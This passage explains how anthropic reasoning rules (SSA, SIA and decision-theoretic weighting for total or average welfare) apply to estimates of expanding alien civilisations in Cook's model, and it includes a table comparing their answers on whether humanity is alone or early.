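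In the simulation, other civilisations would on average have settled 95% of the space our descendants could reach before our descendants got there. Without us, they would later have reached 64% of the remaining 5%, bringing the total to about 98%. Changing the dates at which planets and civilisations form moves the 64% to between 49% and 81%.

SIA favours universes in which few civilisations expand, because they leave room for more copies of us. Decision weights also account for each copy's chance of influencing a large future, which is lower in those universes. The two effects roughly cancel, so someone who cares about total consequences can plan using an ordinary estimate of humanity's chance of expanding.

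The advice also depends on what you value. If you care about average rather than total welfare, other expanders make your contribution a smaller share of the whole, so crowded universes matter less. In Cook's balanced version, universes where we are alone get 89% of the weight if you care about average welfare, compared with 0.2% if you care about total welfare.

Interactions between expanders could change both results. If they fight over space and destroy resources, someone who cares about the total has more reason to focus on universes without neighbours. If they trade on very good terms, someone who cares about the average has more reason to focus on universes with neighbours.

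### Early, alone or one of many

The table compares the rules using Cook's range of starting assumptions. The decision rows show how much weight to give each possibility when making a decision, not how probable it is.

| Rule | Are we alone in the observable universe? | Are we early compared with the whole future? | Are we one of many arising at about the same time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, civilisations that have not expanded | Probably (64–92%) | Probably not, because few planets outlast Earth or a deadline is near | Likely only if long-lived planets are habitable |
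| SSA, all observers | Probably (68–95%) | Probably not, because a populous future would make us very unusual | Unlikely |
| SIA | Almost certainly not (under 0.1%) | Near the middle in Cook's best-fitting universe | Yes, especially if the universe became safe recently |
| Decision-theoretic, total welfare | Act as if not (0.2%) | Act as if somewhat early among expanders | Act as if there are others, but not very many |
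| Decision-theoretic, average welfare | Act as if alone (70–94%) | Act as if few or none will follow | Act as if not |

SIA and the total-welfare approach agree that other expanding civilisations exist but differ on how many. In Cook's best-fitting universe, about 7,000 expanders arise in each volume the size of the observable universe, and 62% of them end up with more territory than our descendants would. The universe that matters most to someone who cares about total welfare has only about 150 per volume, and our descendants would hold more territory than about 80% of the others. Someone who cares about total welfare should therefore give extra weight to the possibility that humanity is early, because the earliest expanders get the most space and so their choices affect the most.
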